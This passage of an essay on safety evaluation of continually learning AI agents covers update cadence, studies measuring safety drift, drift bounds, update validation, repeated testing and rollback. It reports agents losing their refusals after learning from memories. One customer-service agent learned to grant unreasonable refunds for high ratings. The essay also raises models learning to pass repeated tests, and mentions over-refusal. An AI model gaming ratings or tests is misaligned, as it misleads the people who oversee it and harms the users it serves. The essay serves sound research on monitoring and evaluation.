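Continual learning doesn't always remove the last-mover advantage, however. Cursor tests each new checkpoint before releasing it, so a check still comes last in every round, although it has to fit into a cycle of about five hours.

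### How old a tested version is

A system that updates every five hours goes through

24 × 365 / 5 = 1,752

versions a year. Suppose a thorough safety evaluation takes two weeks (an assumed figure). During that time the system makes

14 × 24 / 5 = 67.2

updates, so the evaluators' report describes a version about 67 updates old on the day they finish it. If they immediately start on the newest version, the old report will be about 134 updates out of date before the next one replaces it. In a year they can test 26 versions, or 1.5% of the total. To test them all, they would need about 67 evaluations running at any one time.

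Chan's talks include a more extreme scenario, in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute. That would produce about 263 million versions a year.

The same number of updates can change a system's behavior by very different amounts. Suppose each update changes the help desk's logit for refunding fraud tickets by 0.01, starting from a 10% chance of a refund. If all 67 updates raise the logit, the chance rises to about 18%. If each is equally likely to raise or lower it, the changes mostly cancel, and the chance typically ends up between 9% and 11%. An old report can therefore still be accurate, but the evaluator needs evidence about the direction and size of the updates to know whether it is.

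### Drift that researchers have measured

Several teams have measured how an agent's safety changes as it learns from its own experience. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that change their weights, memory, tools or workflow. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies seven models that build up memories of harmless tasks while their weights stay fixed. *SEABench* (2026) uses histories from a stress-testing program to compare agents that learned from experience with copies that didn't.

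| Study | What the agent learned from | What the team measured | Without learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Its own notes on three rounds of coding tasks | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues | 20 rounds of changes to its workflow, aimed at better coding | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Memories of harmless web tasks (GPT-4o) | Harmful browser requests carried out | 37% | 50% |
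| Zhao and colleagues | Memories of harmless web tasks (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) | Harmful browser requests carried out | 17% | 23% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Memories of harmless household tasks (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) | Harmful household instructions carried out | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| SEABench | Earlier tasks, with the weights fixed | Attempts that ended in a safety failure | 24% | 32% |

The coding agent's first snapshot refused almost every harmful request, so testing only that snapshot would have made the agent look safe. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the problem appeared only when the model used its memories. Inspecting the data would not have revealed it, because every task behind the memories was harmless.

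In one experiment that closely resembles the help desk, Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent with a memory through 100 rounds of simulated conversations and gave it 10 test questions every 10 rounds. The agent behaved stably until round 60, when its safety dropped suddenly and sharply. The logs show that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and that it then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Ten questions are too few to measure the failure rate precisely, but the logs support this explanation of the drop.

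A model that trained for 200 steps on coding tasks it had set itself became gradually less safe as its weights changed. An evaluator who schedules tests to catch gradual drift could miss a sudden change in memory for weeks.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases by hand, each with a set of past experiences that favoured a bad shortcut. In one, a medical agent whose memories linked reassurance with success told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. Leading models took actions that harmed the interests of users or others in more than 60% of the cases, and never did so without the memories. Since the team chose memories likely to elicit such actions, the result shows that the models are susceptible but doesn't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use.

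Zhao and colleagues tested whether the extra text alone made the agent less safe by removing the memories and lengthening the model's standing instructions by the same amount. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful browser requests, close to its original 37%, compared with 51% when it built up memories as it worked. The content of the memories mattered, and retrieving more of them at once made the agent less safe. Most of the memories showed how to complete a task, and none showed when to refuse one.

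Some of the measured decline in safety reflects greater competence. Zhao and colleagues examined household cases in which Claude had changed from safe to unsafe, and attributed 39% of them mainly to formatting. The model had learned the right output format from its memories, so it could complete harmful tasks that it had previously bungled. The snapshot test had counted those earlier failures as safe behaviour. SEABench similarly found that learning raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 35.7% to 47.2% while safety failures also increased.

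Zhao and colleagues tested the agents every 20 steps and found that unsafe behaviour rose early and stayed high. It got worse in runs of up to 800 steps.

These experiments show that drift can happen without an attacker, but not how common it is. SEABench warns that its histories may not be representative, and many of the models in the other two studies are now well behind the best current models. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that how common drift is remains unknown, and recommends experiments with harmless experience, fixed safety tests and records of which candidate updates the system kept and which it rejected. Zhao and colleagues' design already has harmless experience and fixed tests, so the main gap is evidence from ordinary deployments.

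A safety evaluation also has to test short-lived updates. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that test-time training can weaken a model's safety training.

### What bounded, readable and reversible updates preserve

The case against snapshot tests is strongest when a system's updates are unbounded, unreadable and irreversible. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats each of these properties as a matter of degree. It expresses cautious optimism that ordinary behavioural tests, without months of simulated use, will be enough for systems whose learning is text-based and sufficiently bounded.

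If an agent's memories are readable, a monitor can inspect what the agent knows as well as what it is doing, and a filter can check what the agent kept from its reading. Readable memories also make repair easier. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, an operator can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

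Reading the notes in the agents' memories one by one wouldn't have prevented the drift that Zhao and colleagues measured, because the notes were sensible instructions for ordinary tasks. Being able to read the notes helps most when a single note is harmful, and less when harmless notes combine to make an agent too ready to act.

Because the weights never changed, clearing the memory would still have restored the model that the team tested at the start. This is a considerable advantage over weight updates, although clearing the memory can't undo anything the agent has already done.

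A developer can also keep the old method by slowing down releases. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expects companies to keep their least bounded learners mostly in-house and release snapshots only as fast as they can evaluate them. If each evaluation took two weeks, the public would get 26 tested versions a year instead of 1,752 mostly untested ones. Users would wait at least two weeks for anything new, and the company's own staff would still use the untested versions.

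Chan suggests two methods that may still work when a system is updated frequently. One is a classifier that checks each output during use. The other is metamorphic testing, which checks whether related questions get consistent answers, and can be used even if the right answer has changed. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, whatever the current laws are. She doubts that these methods are sufficient. An evaluator could check, for instance, that the help desk agent's decisions on fraud tickets don't depend on the customer's name, but the agent would still pass if it went from granting 10% of those tickets to granting 50%, equally for every name.

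### Limits on distance from a tested version

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists drift bounds as one possible response. These would keep a deployed system within some measurable distance of its tested state and trigger a new evaluation if it went further. This approach assumes that the tested snapshot still largely controls behaviour and that the optimizer makes only small adjustments to it.

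The bound has to limit the total change from the tested version, not just the change from the previous one, because small changes add up. If each update moved the help desk's logit by 0.01, 1,752 updates in the same direction would move it by about 17.5.

Developers also have to choose what to measure. For the help desk, limiting the logit directly limits the chance of a refund. In a large network, however, a small change to the weights might greatly affect a few important decisions. Measuring behaviour instead can miss such changes if the results are averaged. Suppose one ticket in 1,000 carries a fraud warning, and the chance of a refund on those tickets rises from 10% to 90% while nothing else changes. The average chance across all tickets rises by only 0.08 percentage points. A useful bound would therefore need separate limits for situations where mistakes are most harmful.

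Another proposal is to separate stable components that produce safety behaviour from components that learn. This would let an evaluator test the stable part once and rely on the result for longer. Present networks have no such separation, since the weights that make a model refuse harmful requests also serve other purposes. Even an unchanged safety component might not help if the rest of the system learned to bypass it.

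### Validating an update before it takes effect

Validation treats the decision to accept an update as the main point of control. The optimizer can propose any change, but the change affects the policy only if a separate check approves it.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, designed a system of this kind for robots that handle objects on a table. It keeps a store of written safety rules, covering hazards such as liquids near electronic devices, and works as follows:

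1. A small model selects the rules that apply to the task and the scene, and a planner uses them to write a sequence of actions.
2. A model called the Safety Inspector checks the plan, and the robot acts only if the plan passes.
3. If it fails, the Inspector corrects the list of rules and the planner tries again. After three failed inspections, the robot asks a person for help.
4. A separate reviewer examines the Inspector's correction. If the reviewer approves, the system trains the rule selector and the Inspector on the correction and adds any new rules to the store.

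The robot therefore has one check on its actions and another on what it learns from them. An incorrect correction might spoil one plan, but the reviewer can stop it from affecting later ones. The reviewer is a model following a prompt, so it can make mistakes. It doesn't learn, so an evaluator could test it as a frozen system. The Inspector does learn, so the safety check on next month's plans may differ from the one the evaluator tested.

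Even a good check will miss some updates if there are enough of them. Suppose one in 20 of a system's 1,752 yearly updates is harmful, and the check catches 99% of those. There will be about 88 harmful updates, and the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99⁸⁸ ≈ 0.59

A check that considers each update separately, like a person reading memories one by one, can miss updates that look harmless alone but are harmful together. Testing the whole system with the update in place, as Cursor does with its checkpoints, can catch these combinations.

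### Repeated testing

Repeated testing relies less on any one part of the system. It assumes that the combined system determines later behaviour and changes slowly enough for the next test to come in time. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testing after every update would be ideal, but consider it infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn separately from each user.

One proposal is to run many copies of the system through long simulated histories before release, with scripted inputs, simulated users who react to the system, and inputs the system chooses. Testers would pause learning at regular intervals and measure what each copy can do and what it tends to do. The results would also be used to train a monitor to predict how a deployed copy will change, so that staff can intervene before the change happens.

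The forecasts might fail if tiny differences in experience lead to very different behaviour, as tiny differences in today's weather can change the weather weeks later. They might also fail if a system has several stable patterns of behaviour and the simulations reach only the harmless ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that no finite set of good histories can rule out a harmful pattern, although a single bad history proves that one exists. They don't know how common these problems are in real learning systems, and recommend finding out by testing the memory-based systems already in use.

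The tests can also change the system they measure. Both Chan and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warn that a model might learn to pass tests it meets repeatedly. Evaluators can reduce this risk by testing a copy with learning turned off and keeping the results out of the live system's data. Some risk remains if developers keep only the updates that pass a fixed set of tests, because this favours versions that do well on those tests, including versions that are unsafe in ways the tests miss.

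Looking inside the network could make frequent checks less work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines that researchers have found 50 internal features responsible for refusing harmful requests. A program could check those features after every batch of updates and might detect damage before behaviour changed. But researchers don't yet have mature methods for tracking such features as the network learns, and the system might also develop a new way of causing harm that leaves all 50 unchanged.

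### Rollback

Pacchiardi and colleagues also recommend circuit breakers, which would pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict the system well. Rolling back to an old snapshot returns control to it only briefly if the same update rule and feedback keep running, as the help desk's refund habit showed. Staff therefore also need to pause learning until they have found the cause.

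A log of updates would help operators find the experience that caused a problem. In Shao and colleagues' customer-service run, the records led back to one refund and its rating. If the operators had discovered this at round 70, they could have restored the agent's memory from round 50 and left out that experience. When a system learns by updating its weights, one lesson may be mixed up with thousands of others, so staff would probably have to go back to an earlier checkpoint and lose everything the system had learned since.

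With back-to-back two-week evaluations, returning to the newest fully tested version would discard between 67 and 134 updates. Some of these might contain important corrections, so going back could restore an old fault while removing a new one. The restored version might also work poorly if conditions have changed since its test. An evaluator should therefore test both the restored version and the procedure for going back, including how long it takes and what the system does in the meantime.

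### Alignment training that continues

If later learning can wear away a model's safety training, developers could keep adding more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests feeding failures caught by monitors back into training, so that monitoring and training improve each other. This remedy treats the optimizer as an important point of control and tries to keep a safety signal among the signals it responds to. The paper also says that continual learning for large agents is still mostly an open problem.

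Attempts to restore safety have had modest results so far. Shao and colleagues gave one of their self-trained models extra safety training, and its safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training. They also told the coding agent with a memory to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, compared with 99.4% before it had any memories. They described these measures as preliminary, and more thorough training might do better.

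More safety training can also make an agent refuse too much. Zhao and colleagues mixed experiences from 50 harmful tasks into their agents' memories. When these included examples of refusing, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but also completed fewer harmless tasks. An evaluator who counted only harmful actions would have recorded an improvement and missed the drop in harmless tasks completed.
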